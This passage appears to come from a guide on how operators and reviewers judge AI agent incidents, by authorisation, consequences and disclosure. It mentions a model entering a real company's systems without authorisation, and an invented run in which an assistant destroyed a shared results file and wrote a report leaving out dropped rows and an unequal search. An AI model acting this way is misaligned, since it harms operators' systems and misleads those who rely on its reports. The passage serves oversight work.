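The first judgement is whether the action was authorised, which the operator decides by comparing it with the permissions and instructions in force at the time. Opus 4.7 had no authorisation to enter a real company's systems, regardless of what it assumed. But this judgement is only as clear as the instructions, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems the models could attack. In the invented run, if nobody had restricted the assistant's access to the shared results file or told it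 to leave the file alone, the operator should add the missing rule.

The operator judges the consequences by what changed. Losing the old results file is equally serious whatever the assistant intended, and a fair rerun of the comparison will give the same result whether the assistant was careless or trying to get a better score.

A reviewer can check disclosure by comparing the report with the log. In the invented run, the report leaves out the dropped rows and the unequal search. The reviewer needs to know the field to decide which omissions matter, but doesn't need to know whether the assistant made them on purpose. The report would mislead readers either way, and the operator should add the missing facts before anyone relies on the result.
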